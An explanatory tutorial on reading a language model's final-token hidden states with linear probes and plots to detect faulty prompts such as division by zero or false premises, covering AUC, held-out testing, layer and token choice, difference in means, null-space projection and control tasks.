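# Interpreting a Language Model's Final-Token Representations with Linear Probes and Two-Dimensional Plots

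## The basic experiment and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one piece, or token, at a time. Before it produces the first token of a reply, it processes the whole prompt and stores the results as long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, copy out the list for the prompt's last token, called the final-token representation, and try to find out what information it contains. They mostly use linear probes and two-dimensional plots. A linear probe is a simple classifier that scores each list by a weighted sum of its numbers. A two-dimensional plot shows each list as a point, and similar lists tend to lie close together. Much of this work tests whether the numbers differ when a prompt is faulty, such as a question that has no answer, rests on a mistake or is garbled. If they do, a system could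 in principle raise a warning before the model has written anything.

The smallest version of the experiment needs two prompts, "What is 12 ÷ 4?" and "What is 12 ÷ 0?". The second has no answer because division by zero is undefined. The wording is otherwise the same, so the two form a matched pair, meaning prompts that differ only in the fault under study. A researcher runs the model on each prompt, stops before it writes a reply, and saves one vector (an ordered list of numbers) per prompt. Almost any two prompts give different vectors, so a difference within one pair proves nothing. The researcher therefore repeats the procedure for hundreds of pairs, labels each vector "sound" or "faulty", trains a classifier on some of them, tests it on the rest, and usually plots the vectors.

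Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, ran this experiment with 800 pairs of mathematics questions, 50 in each of 16 categories. The faulty questions include divisions by zero, such as 84 ÷ 0, square roots of negative numbers within the reals, and inverses of matrices that have none. Another 800 pairs asked for the value of an expression in the programming language Python, where the faulty expression raises an error or never finishes. Du and Hu ran both sets on eleven models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a network acquires in training). All the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. Du and Hu scored each vector along a single direction, a fixed vector in the same space. The scores separated faulty from sound prompts with an average AUC of 0.939, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

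### From text to vectors to the next word

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's starting vector, called its embedding, in a table. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) mainly uses Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and embeddings of 2,048 numbers each.

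The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 28 of them in this model. A layer has two parts, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out with their formulas. Attention moves information between tokens. For each position it computes weights over the positions it may draw on, weights that add up to 1, and mixes transformed copies of the vectors there in those proportions. The feed-forward network then works on each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector it reads. Each adds its output on top:

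vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

This running total is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A hidden state is the residual stream vector for one token after one layer. If the embeddings count as layer 0, Qwen3-1.7B produces 29 hidden states per token, or 290 for a ten-token prompt. Kazei keeps only the 29 at the last token.

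In the models discussed here, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The hidden states at "12" therefore cannot reflect whether a 4 or a 0 follows, but those at the end of the prompt can. If the last token is the question mark, it has the same embedding in both prompts, so the two final-token vectors are identical before the first layer. Any difference between them in later layers must have come through attention and originated at the divisor.

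To predict the next token, the model multiplies the last token's top-layer vector by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The model then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A single matrix multiplication therefore converts the top-layer vector at the end of the prompt into scores for the first token of the reply. If a model is about to write "3" after one prompt and "Undefined" after the other, its top-layer vectors must differ, and a probe that distinguishes them may be detecting little more than the next token.

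### Five kinds of erroneous input

Division by zero is a convenient fault because nobody disputes that it is one. Other studies introduce other kinds of fault, and the reply a user would want depends on the kind.

| Kind of fault | Example | A fitting reply |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged text | What is the ciaptal of Fcnare? | Paris |
| A question the supplied passage cannot answer | Passage: "The bridge opened in 1932." Question: Who designed it? | The passage names no designer |
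| A formally impossible request | What is 12 ÷ 0? | It has no value |
| A mathematics problem with missing or contradictory conditions | A train travels for 3 hours. How far does it go? | That depends on its speed |
| A false premise | Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity? | The prize was for work on the photoelectric effect |

Damaged text differs from the other cases because the right response is to answer as if the text were intact. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damage prompts by deleting words, replacing them with filler such as "the" and "of", shuffling the letters inside them, or scattering irrelevant sentences ("Fish swim.") through the text. They protect the answer choices and the words that contain the answer, so the correct answer nominally stays the same. But at the heaviest setting, deletion removes nearly all of a multiple-choice question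 except the choices, and a person could only guess.

A question that a passage doesn't answer may well have a correct answer elsewhere. Du and Hu take such questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that deliberately includes unanswerable questions, and match each with an answerable question about the same paragraph. A formally impossible request has no answer anywhere under the rules of mathematics or of the programming language. Whether a request is impossible depends on which rules apply. The equation x² = −5 has no real solutions but two complex ones, so a prompt that omits the word "real" is not faulty. Du and Hu also leave out questions about the future and about real-world quantities nobody knows.

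*TIPS* (2026) counts "over-specified problems with conflicting conditions" among the ill-posed problems, those with no valid answer or with several plausible ones. For example, a problem might say that a girl has 10 apples, gives away 4 and has 7 left. She has 6 apples if the reader trusts the subtraction and 7 if the reader trusts the last statement. *FlowEdit* (2026) treats contradictions this way. One of its two prompts describes the problem to the model as having several valid solutions, depending on which conditions the model trusts, and requests all of them.

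*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) studies false premises using CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions presuppose something untrue. These false premises are unintentional, and the questions with sound premises come from the same forum and period, so CREPE is a harder and more realistic test than invented examples.

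### Held-out data and the AUC

Training data are the labelled vectors used to set a classifier's weights. Held-out data are vectors that the researcher keeps back to test it. *Cross-validation*, a guide from the software library scikit-learn, explains that a program that merely repeated the labels it had seen would score perfectly on them but predict nothing about new cases. This risk is especially high with hidden states because the vectors are so long. With 800 training vectors of 2,048 numbers each, some weighted sum will almost always sort them perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random, so a perfect score on the training data is not evidence that the classifier will work on new cases. Du and Hu trained on half of their prompts, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over five random splits.

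The choice of layer can also make a test result misleading. If a researcher tries all 29 sets of hidden states on the test data and reports the best score, that score can be too high because the same data was used to choose the layer and to measure the result. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) look for a direction that distinguishes correct programs from buggy ones. To avoid this problem, they split their tasks into three parts and use one to find the direction, one to choose the layer, and one to measure the result. Kazei reports the best layer, but warns that a lead of a couple of percentage points over a baseline could come from that choice alone.

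Most of these studies report the result as an AUC. For a probe that gives higher scores to prompts it rates as faulty, the AUC is the fraction of pairs, each with one faulty and one sound prompt, in which the faulty prompt scores higher. For example, if three faulty prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs. The faulty prompts at 0.9 and 0.7 each score above all three sound ones, and the one at 0.4 scores above two of them. That puts 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 of the 9 pairs in the right order, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

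The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here a faulty prompt) scores above a randomly chosen negative one, as Google's *ROC and AUC* explains. A tie counts as half. The curve shows how the share of faulty prompts caught rises with the share of sound prompts wrongly flagged when the researcher lowers the cut-off score for calling a prompt faulty.

The AUC does not depend on a cut-off. In the worked example, a cut-off of 0.5 classifies four of the six prompts correctly and a cut-off of 0.35 classifies five, but the AUC is 0.89 either way. This makes the AUC useful for comparing probes. It is less useful for predicting how an alarm would perform in use, where someone has to pick a cut-off and faulty prompts may be rare. For example, if a probe flags 90% of faulty prompts and 10% of sound ones, then among 1,000 prompts of which 10 are faulty, it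 raises 9 true alarms and 99 false ones.

A property counts as linearly decodable when a linear probe predicts it better than the right baseline on data the probe was not trained on. That baseline is often higher than the AUC of 0.5 that guessing gives. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe on the last prompt token predicts, with an AUC of 0.881, whether the program a model is about to write will pass its tests. Prompt length alone gives an AUC of 0.657, so the baseline here has to include it.

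### Four claims that a good score can seem to support

Suppose the division experiment goes well and the held-out AUC is 0.95. It is tempting to conclude that the model "knows" the question is broken. That phrase can cover at least four claims:

1. The two groups of prompts differ inside the model.
2. The difference concerns the error.
3. The model uses the difference.
4. The model will answer wrongly.

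A high held-out AUC supports the claim that the groups differ, and by itself it supports nothing further down the list.

The difference a probe finds may not concern the error if something else also varies with the label. In a set made up only of division questions, every faulty prompt has a 0 after the division sign, and a probe could score perfectly by responding to that digit. Adding sound prompts such as 12 × 0 and 0 ÷ 12 would expose a probe that responds to any zero. Variety also helps, which is one reason to use 16 categories of impossible mathematics. Du and Hu also checked that prompt length did not predict the label (length alone scores 0.498). In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe sorted three types of reasoning task with 100% accuracy and a plot showed three cleanly separated clusters, but task format accounted for all of the separation. The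 problem is less severe for Wagner's probes, which reach 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware, a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions, while a classifier given only the words of the question reaches 0.87.

A hidden state can also contain information that no later layer uses, so, as Kazei points out, finding a direction with a probe doesn't settle whether the model uses it. Researchers usually test this by steering, which means adding the direction to the hidden states while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. When Du and Hu steered the open model Mistral-7B, its replies switched between answering and pointing out the fault 33 to 44 percentage points more often than when they added a random vector of the same size. Steering Qwen3-14B on the mathematics questions failed to produce the switch either way. Without steering, models in the study sometimes replied that cot(−540°)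 is 0, although it is undefined and a probe could pick out such prompts.

Predicting a wrong answer is a different task from detecting a faulty prompt. A model can respond well to a faulty prompt, for example by replying "undefined" to 12 ÷ 0, and it can get a long multiplication wrong even when the prompt is sound. Garg and Beck tested both tasks on the same five models. Their probes detected damaged prompts almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00 from the earliest layers on. Probes trained on damaged prompts to predict whether the model would fail to recover the right answer had an average AUC of 0.78.

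## Why researchers read the last token of the prompt

Most studies of faulty prompts keep only the hidden states at the last token. These are the only hidden states that can reflect the whole prompt, because no token can attend to later ones. The model also computes the first token of its reply from the last token's top-layer vector, so anything in the prompt that affects that first token must do so through this position.

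Both points concern what can reach the last token, and neither says how much of the prompt ends up there. That depends on attention, the only part of a layer that brings in anything from other tokens. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give a formula for its output. With a single attention head (real layers have many and add up their outputs), the vector that attention adds to token i at layer ℓ is

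a(i, ℓ) = sum over all j ≤ i of w(i, j) × V x(j, ℓ − 1)

where x(j, ℓ − 1) is token j's vector after the previous layer, w(i, j) is the attention weight, and V is a matrix that the model acquired in training. The feed-forward network can then process what attention has delivered, but it can't fetch anything more.

A token with an attention weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the last token's representation, even though the last token formally attends to it. The representation must also fit into a vector of fixed length, 2,048 numbers in Qwen3-1.7B, whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand. The model doesn't need a full summary at the last token, because the later tokens of its reply can attend to the prompt directly. A model could represent a contradiction at the token where it occurs, leave the last token's representation almost unchanged, and use that information only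 halfway through its reply. If a probe at the last token finds nothing, the information may still exist elsewhere.

### How information reaches the last token

Geva and colleagues traced this movement in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 sentences per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model correctly continues with "Apple". They then blocked the last token from attending to chosen tokens across a band of neighbouring layers, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut it by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, and that effect peaked in earlier layers. From these and further tests they proposed three steps:

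1. Early layers add many associated facts to the vector at the subject's last token. Most of this comes from the feed-forward parts: switching off the early ones removed about 88% of the recognisable associations in GPT-2.
2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the sentence.
3. Attention in the upper layers extracts the matching fact from the subject's vector and adds it to the last token.

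The evidence for the third step is the most relevant to probing. In 68% of the GPT-2 sentences, the right answer was the top-scoring word in at least one layer's attention output at the last token. In the subject's own vector, the same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. The last token therefore received mostly "Apple", and much of what the model had assembled about Beats Music did not reach it. The details vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models the early attention layers contribute more than the feed-forward parts at the subject's last token.

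Garg and Beck asked a similar question about damaged prompts, using activation patching. They ran the model on the intact prompt and saved its hidden states. Then, while running it on the damaged prompt, they replaced the hidden states at chosen positions in one layer with the saved ones and measured how much the score of the correct answer changed.

Garg and Beck's clearest results come from a 10-layer model without feed-forward parts, which they trained on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They damaged some sequences by replacing numbers with zeros. In the first layer, patching a damaged position changed the answer's score about 20 times as much as patching an intact one. By layers 3 and 4 (counting from 0), patching intact positions had the larger effect. In the late layers, nearly all of the effect came from the last position, which had 17 times the effect of the other intact positions.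 Five pretrained models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters showed the same shift, though the depth at which it happened varied with the task. Garg and Beck could test those models only on misspelt and replaced words, because deleting or inserting words changes the number of tokens, so the positions in the intact and damaged prompts no longer match.

The end of that sequence follows from the architecture. After the final layer, only the last token's vector affects the next token, so patching any other position there can't change the score. The early concentration at the damaged tokens and the depth of the switch are empirical findings. Garg and Beck averaged absolute changes, so their results show where a swap affects the answer, but not that the model repairs the damage there. Their probes detected some trace of the damage at the last token from the first layers on.

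### Which layer to read

The last token's vector summarises the prompt, but the model also uses it to predict the next token. This gives researchers a reason to avoid the top layers, where preparing for that prediction may displace other information. The evidence mostly supports this, but the size of the effect varies a good deal.

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports more than 54,000 probing runs on 24 text-classification tasks. In every model it considers, intermediate layers, read after a normalisation step inside the layer, beat the final layer. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used small non-linear classifiers to predict whether a finished answer was wrong. They also found that the best layer was always a middle one, though which one depended on the dataset and the model. To explain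 this, they estimated how many independent coordinates the vectors need at each layer. This number often peaked once in the middle layers and again near the output. They suggest that the first peak reflects meaning and the second reflects surface wording, which returns as the model gets closer to choosing a word. Picking the layer at the first peak gave good results, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

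Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a much flatter curve. One of their experiments reads the last prompt token before any reply. They gave three models 4,000 factual questions, collected six answers to each from each model, and trained probes to separate questions with at least one correct answer from questions with none. The AUCs at several depths were:

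| Share of layers passed | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.782 | 0.764 | 0.650 |
| 1/4 | 0.888 | 0.918 | 0.885 |
| 3/8 | 0.911 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| 1/2 | 0.918 | 0.947 | 0.937 |
| 5/8 | 0.919 | 0.948 | 0.928 |
| 7/8 | 0.921 | 0.943 | 0.915 |

Reading from too early a layer lowers the score far more here than reading from too late a layer, and LLaMA's best score comes from the deepest layer tested. The sweep stops at seven eighths of the depth, so it can't rule out a drop in the final layers. Still, any layer from about 40% of the depth to well past the middle is a reasonable first choice for a new study. A paper that reports a sharp peak at one layer should show that the peak also appears in new data.

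A probe can also work best at a different layer from the one where the model uses the information. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of two tasks Gemma-3-27B would choose to do. Predictions on held-out data were best around layer 32, but steering the model's choices with the same kind of direction worked only between layers 17 and 26, with the strongest effect at layer 23.

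### Which token is "last"

"The last token" can mean several different positions. Chat models receive the user's text inside a template, a fixed frame of special tokens. After the user's final word come a marker that ends the user's turn, tokens that begin the assistant's turn, and often a newline before the reply. The last token is therefore a question mark if a researcher feeds in the bare question, but a newline or a marker if they apply the template. Sadeghi and Becker used no template, even though their models were trained for chat, and their factual prompts end in "A:".

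Template tokens are the same in every prompt, so their vectors are identical before the first layer, and a probe can't succeed just by recognising the token it reads. With bare text, a probe could separate faulty prompts from sound ones by punctuation alone if the faulty ones ended in a full stop and the sound ones in a question mark.

Which template token a probe reads seems to matter little for its accuracy. Gilg and colleagues compared the end-of-turn marker, the token that names the assistant's role and the final newline. On Gemma, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's measured preferences differed by less than 0.01 across the three tokens. An average over the words of the task did visibly worse. On Qwen-3.5-122B, the two later tokens did slightly better than the end-of-turn marker.

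The model can still use these positions differently. In Gemma, Gilg and colleagues replaced the hidden states at the end-of-turn marker with those from a prompt that listed the two tasks in the opposite order. Patching all layers this way reversed the model's choice in 57% of cases, while patching only the newline directly after the marker had no effect. When they patched the marker one layer at a time, the choice reversed more than half the time in layers 28 to 34 but almost never from layer 35 on, presumably because information about the choice had already passed to later tokens. Probes could still read the preference at the marker well beyond layer 35, so a probe there would be reading information the model had already finished using.

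*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) describes probes at the last five token positions of prompts about pain and pleasure. The probes distinguished pain from pleasure perfectly at the last token, but decoded the intensity of the feeling better one to three tokens earlier. These results should be read with some caution because the analysis takes the best score over every layer and position, and considering more scores can't lower the maximum.

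Padding can make code read the wrong token. Software usually runs many prompts at once and pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens to match the length of the longest. If the dummy tokens go on the right, code that takes the final position reads a dummy token for every prompt shorter than the longest. The code raises no error, and the amount of padding depends on prompt length, which may differ between faulty and sound prompts. Garg and Beck put the padding on the left, so the final position is always a real token.

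Other studies use "last token" to mean the final token of the model's answer. The vector at that token can reflect the answer as well as the prompt, so a score computed from it is weak evidence of what the model represented before it replied.

### Averages and answer tokens

Sadeghi and Becker compared reading the last token with averaging over many tokens, using complete texts. For true and false answers to questions, the last token gave an AUC of 0.957 to 0.969, and averaging over the answer's tokens lowered it by 0.007 to 0.016. For positive and negative reviews, averaging raised the AUC by 0.006 to 0.015, but none of the gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They suggest that averaging does no harm there because sentiment is spread over the whole review. Applying the last-token direction to every token and keeping the highest score did worse in all six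 comparisons, by as much as 0.10, which shows that a direction fitted at one position doesn't necessarily work at another.

For code, the better choice of token position depends on the benchmark. Ribeiro and colleagues gave models a task with a candidate program and looked for a direction in the models' representations that marks correct programs. Averaging over the program's tokens worked better on BigCodeBench, whose tasks call external software libraries. The last token worked better on HumanEval, a set of short self-contained problems. Across both benchmarks, the choice of position alone explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy, while its combination with the benchmark explained 12%.

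If the aim is to find out whether an answer is wrong, there is a better place to look than the prompt. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, read the exact answer token, for example "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, probes for wrong answers reached these AUCs:

| Position | Trivia questions | Mathematics |
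|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 |

A prompt's hidden states are the same each time the model answers it, so any probe on the last prompt token must score a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question identically. At best, the probe can estimate how likely the model is to succeed. Orgad and colleagues found a strong signal right after the prompt, which they interpret as such an estimate.

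The exact answer token is awkward to use because researchers must first find it, which Orgad and colleagues did with a language model. Wang and colleagues propose reading the end of the first generated sentence, which worked better than the last generated token because long answers often drift or repeat themselves. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that, for financial questions, averaging the representations of all the answer's tokens worked better than using the last prompt token in three model families. Those averages already gave an AUC of 0.67 to 0.70 at the embedding layer, before any attention, so part of their success comes from which words the answer contains.

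Researchers can still use the last prompt token to detect a faulty prompt. Whether "What is 12 ÷ 0?" has an answer does not depend on what the model writes, and a warning issued before the reply has to be based on the prompt.

### What one typo does to the vector

Another weakness of reading a single position is that its vector depends on how far away an error in the prompt is. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced letters with their keyboard neighbours in 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words. They measured the angle between the hidden states before and after the change in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the altered token, one typo rotated the vector by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer, and hardly changed its length. About ten tokens later, the rotation had fallen below 15% of its original size.

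Rotating a vector of length R by an angle θ moves its tip by 2R sin(θ/2), which limits how much a linear probe's score can change. A 50-degree rotation moves the tip by about 85% of the vector's length, and a 5-degree rotation moves it by about 9%.

David and colleagues then measured the rotation at the end-of-turn marker in layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B, where a last-token probe might read:

| Change to the prompt | Tokens before the marker | Rotation at the marker |
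|---|---|---|
| One letter replaced by a neighbouring key | 10 | 4.7° |
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° |
| Question mark replaced by a full stop | 1 | 7.9° |
| Question mark replaced by a slash | 1 | 26.4° |
| A different prompt altogether | – | 34.6° |

Replacing a question mark with a slash doesn't change what the question means, but it rotates the vector three quarters as far as switching to an unrelated prompt does. Small edits affect the vector especially strongly in short prompts, because every word is near the end. In a question about the capital of France, changing "France" to "Crance" rotated the vector at the marker by 44.2 degrees, though the model still answered Paris.

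A probe can easily detect a small rotation if the shift is in a consistent direction, so 4 degrees may be enough if every typo pushes the vector the same way. The ten-token figure may also not apply to other faults. A typo that doesn't obscure the meaning has little bearing on the answer, whereas a missing condition in a mathematics problem might keep affecting every later token. David and colleagues did not test faults of that kind.

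A fault's distance from the last token can still distort comparisons between kinds of fault. The zero in "What is 12 ÷ 0?" is almost at the end of the prompt, but a false premise may come twenty tokens earlier. If a probe detects the division by zero more reliably, its position could be the reason. Researchers can reduce this problem by placing the fault at the same distance from the end in every prompt. David and colleagues added a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens and read the representation at its last token, which made their probe for malicious requests much less sensitive to typos. In a study of damaged text, the same suffix might weaken the signal the researcher wants to measure.

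## What a linear probe measures

Once a researcher has chosen a token and a layer, each prompt is a single vector, and a linear probe turns that vector into a score. The most common linear probe is logistic regression. For a hidden state h made of d numbers, it computes

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the weights w and the offset b, and p is the estimated probability that the prompt is faulty. A score of z = 0 gives p = 0.5. If the vectors had only two numbers, the points with z = 0 would form a straight line. With d numbers, they form a flat surface called a hyperplane, which separates the prompts the probe classifies as faulty from those it classifies as sound.

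Training looks for the weights that minimise

loss = −(1/n) × sum over all n prompts of [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ(w₁² + … + w_d²)

where y is 1 for a faulty prompt and 0 for a sound one. The first part, the cross-entropy, punishes confident mistakes. A prompt adds 0.11 to the sum if the probe gives its true label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1. The second part is regularisation, a penalty on large weights whose strength λ the researcher picks. Without the penalty, training never settles when some hyperplane sorts every training prompt correctly, because doubling the weights always lowers the loss a little more. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, note that this kind of training has no false minima to get stuck in, so two researchers with the same data should end up with the same probe. The language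 model's own parameters stay fixed throughout.

### From hidden states to a reported score

A careful study goes through five steps:

1. Split the prompts into training, validation and test parts. Near-copies such as "84 ÷ 0" and "85 ÷ 0" belong in the same part, or the test measures recognition of familiar prompts.
2. Scale each of the d coordinates by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise the penalty bears hardest on coordinates with small values, which need large weights. The means and deviations come from the training part alone, and the same numbers then apply to the other two.
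3. Fit one probe per layer on the training part.
4. Pick the layer, and the value of λ, that does best on the validation part.
5. Score that one probe on the test part and report the result.

When prompts are scarce, cross-validation replaces the fixed split. Kazei divides 784 questions into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Between scaling and fitting, Kazei also reduces each vector from 2,048 numbers to 16 with PCA, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The probe then has 17 numbers to learn instead of 2,049. In each round, Kazei computes the scaling and PCA from only the four training parts.

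### Why a perfect training score proves nothing

If three points on a plane are not all on one line and each is labeled "sound" or "faulty" at random, a straight line can always separate the labels. This is not always possible with four points. For example, no straight line can separate the labels if two opposite corners of a square are "sound" and the other two are "faulty".

The same count holds in any number of dimensions. A hyperplane separates n points if its d weights and offset give every faulty point a score of exactly 1 and every sound point a score of exactly −1. These conditions are n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. If the points are in general position, meaning that no equation follows from the others, a solution exists whenever n is at most d + 1. Many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a hyperplane can separate up to 4,097 prompts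 under any labels. Perfect training accuracy on 800 prompts is therefore guaranteed. Even with 8,194 prompts, a hyperplane can reproduce half of all possible labellings.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) treats an AUC of 1.000 as a sign that two conditions are perfectly linearly separable in the model's hidden states. When there are fewer prompts than dimensions, that score is informative only if the probe was tested on prompts it did not train on. Alain and Bengio gave a similar warning about image networks, where some early layers produce millions of numbers per image. They recommended reducing that number before training a probe, because an overfitted probe does not give a meaningful measurement.

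Choosing the layer on the test data also inflates accuracy, though less obviously. Suppose the hidden states contain no trace of the fault, and the test set has 50 faulty and 50 sound prompts. Each probe's accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the probes at 29 layers were independent, the best accuracy would average about 60%. The inflation is usually smaller because layers are far from independent, since each one adds to the vector it receives.

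The layer where a probe scores highest can also be an accident. One of Kazei's probes predicts whether Qwen3-1.7B will correctly answer each of 153 questions about obscure facts. It scores highest at layer 7, with 80.5%, but layers 1 to 28 all score within one standard deviation of that, so the peak doesn't show that layer 7 is special.

### Difference in means

A simpler way to get a direction is to average the hidden states of each class and subtract:

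v = (mean of the faulty vectors) − (mean of the sound vectors)

A new prompt's score is the dot product of its vector with v, which is again a weighted sum. There is no loss to minimise and no λ to choose. Held-out data are still necessary because each training prompt pulls its class's mean slightly towards itself.

Difference in means and logistic regression can give very different directions. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, and three sound prompts are at (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4), while their faulty partners are at (1, 0), (3, 2) and (5, 4). The means are (2, 2) and (3, 2), so the difference in means is (1, 0). Logistic regression with a weak penalty gives a direction close to (1, −1).

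| Direction | Scores of sound prompts | Scores of faulty prompts | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, (1, 0) | 0, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression, (1, −1) | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |

We can think of the first coordinate as the topic of the prompt plus the fault, and the second as the topic alone. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so the difference in means gives it no weight. Logistic regression uses it to subtract the topic from the first coordinate, which leaves the fault. How much of the topic it subtracts depends on the penalty λ. When the classes are of equal size and λ is very large, the logistic direction approaches the difference in means.

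Kazei found a similar difference in a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, where the task was to tell questions the model would refuse from questions it would answer wrongly. At the last layer, the probe's direction and the difference in means were 63 degrees apart. According to Kazei, the difference in means reflected what the questions were about and how recent their subjects were, while the probe mainly reflected how the reply would open. Ribeiro and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of the difference in means, which mixes every property that differs systematically between the classes into one direction.

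The difference in means can still be more reliable than logistic regression on new data. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) compared the two methods on four sets of questions about supplied passages. When training and test questions came from the same set, logistic regression identified about 87% of the unanswerable questions and the difference in means identified 82% to 84%, depending on the model. On sets the methods had not trained on, these figures dropped by an average of 30.2% for logistic regression and only 7.4% for the difference in means. A plausible reason is that logistic regression uses any coordinate that helps, including ones that help in only one dataset. But some of the robustness of the difference in means may come from how its direction was selected. Lavi and colleagues computed a direction for each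 layer and each of several tokens, then kept the one that most increased the model's tendency to abstain when they added it to the hidden states. Logistic regression also transferred better to one of the four sets, MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

### Removing what sound prompts have in common

Du and Hu deal with the topic problem before they take any averages. They run PCA on the sound training prompts and keep the 100 directions u₁ to u₁₀₀ along which those prompts vary most. From every vector, sound or faulty, they then remove the part that lies along these directions:

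R(h) = h − [(h · u₁)u₁ + (h · u₂)u₂ + … + (h · u₁₀₀)u₁₀₀]

The remainder is at right angles to everything removed, so the technique is called null-space projection. The direction is the difference in means of the remainders, and a new prompt's score is the cosine of the angle between its remainder and that direction.

In the two-coordinate example, the sound prompts vary only along (1, 1). Removing that direction sends every sound prompt to (0, 0) and every faulty one to (0.5, −0.5). The difference in means now points the same way as logistic regression did, and the AUC rises from 0.67 to 1.

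The gain is smaller in real models. Projection raised Du and Hu's average AUC from 0.907 to 0.939 and helped in 19 of their 22 combinations of model and question set. They attribute this to the removed directions holding topic, wording and sentence structure. An earlier run on a different set of models showed a gain of 22.5 percentage points, so the benefit depends a good deal on the models and data.

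Projection also removes any part of the fault that lies along a discarded direction. That part is large enough that Du and Hu got an average AUC of 0.890 using only the 100 directions they otherwise discard. They also trained a linear support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, in four combinations of model and question set. In three of them, it did at least as well on the full vectors as on the remainders. The information about impossibility is therefore spread over the whole vector, and projection makes it easier for a very simple method to find. Du and Hu chose 100 as a rule of thumb and did not tune it.

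### What a high score means

Alain and Bengio developed their probes for image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained a probe at each layer to predict the same categories as the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

The data-processing inequality implies that a layer can pass on or lose information about the image but cannot add any. Alain and Bengio therefore concluded that depth improves the form of the information. A printout of a photograph's raw bytes contains everything in the picture, but nobody could quickly find a lion in it. On this account, a linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can read a property from a layer.

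Alain and Bengio probed image classifiers for the categories the networks were trained to predict. The last layer of such a network is a linear classifier for those categories, so the network certainly uses what the probes detect. When a researcher probes a language model for a property of their own choosing, such as whether a prompt is faulty, nothing about the model's training guarantees that any component uses that property. A probe can also score well on an untrained network. In a small network for reading handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers while the weights were still random.

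#### Control tasks

A flexible enough probe may learn the task itself rather than read the answer from the model's representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an older language model, using 45 classes such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of the 45 labels to each word in the vocabulary and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. These labels have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label.

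| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
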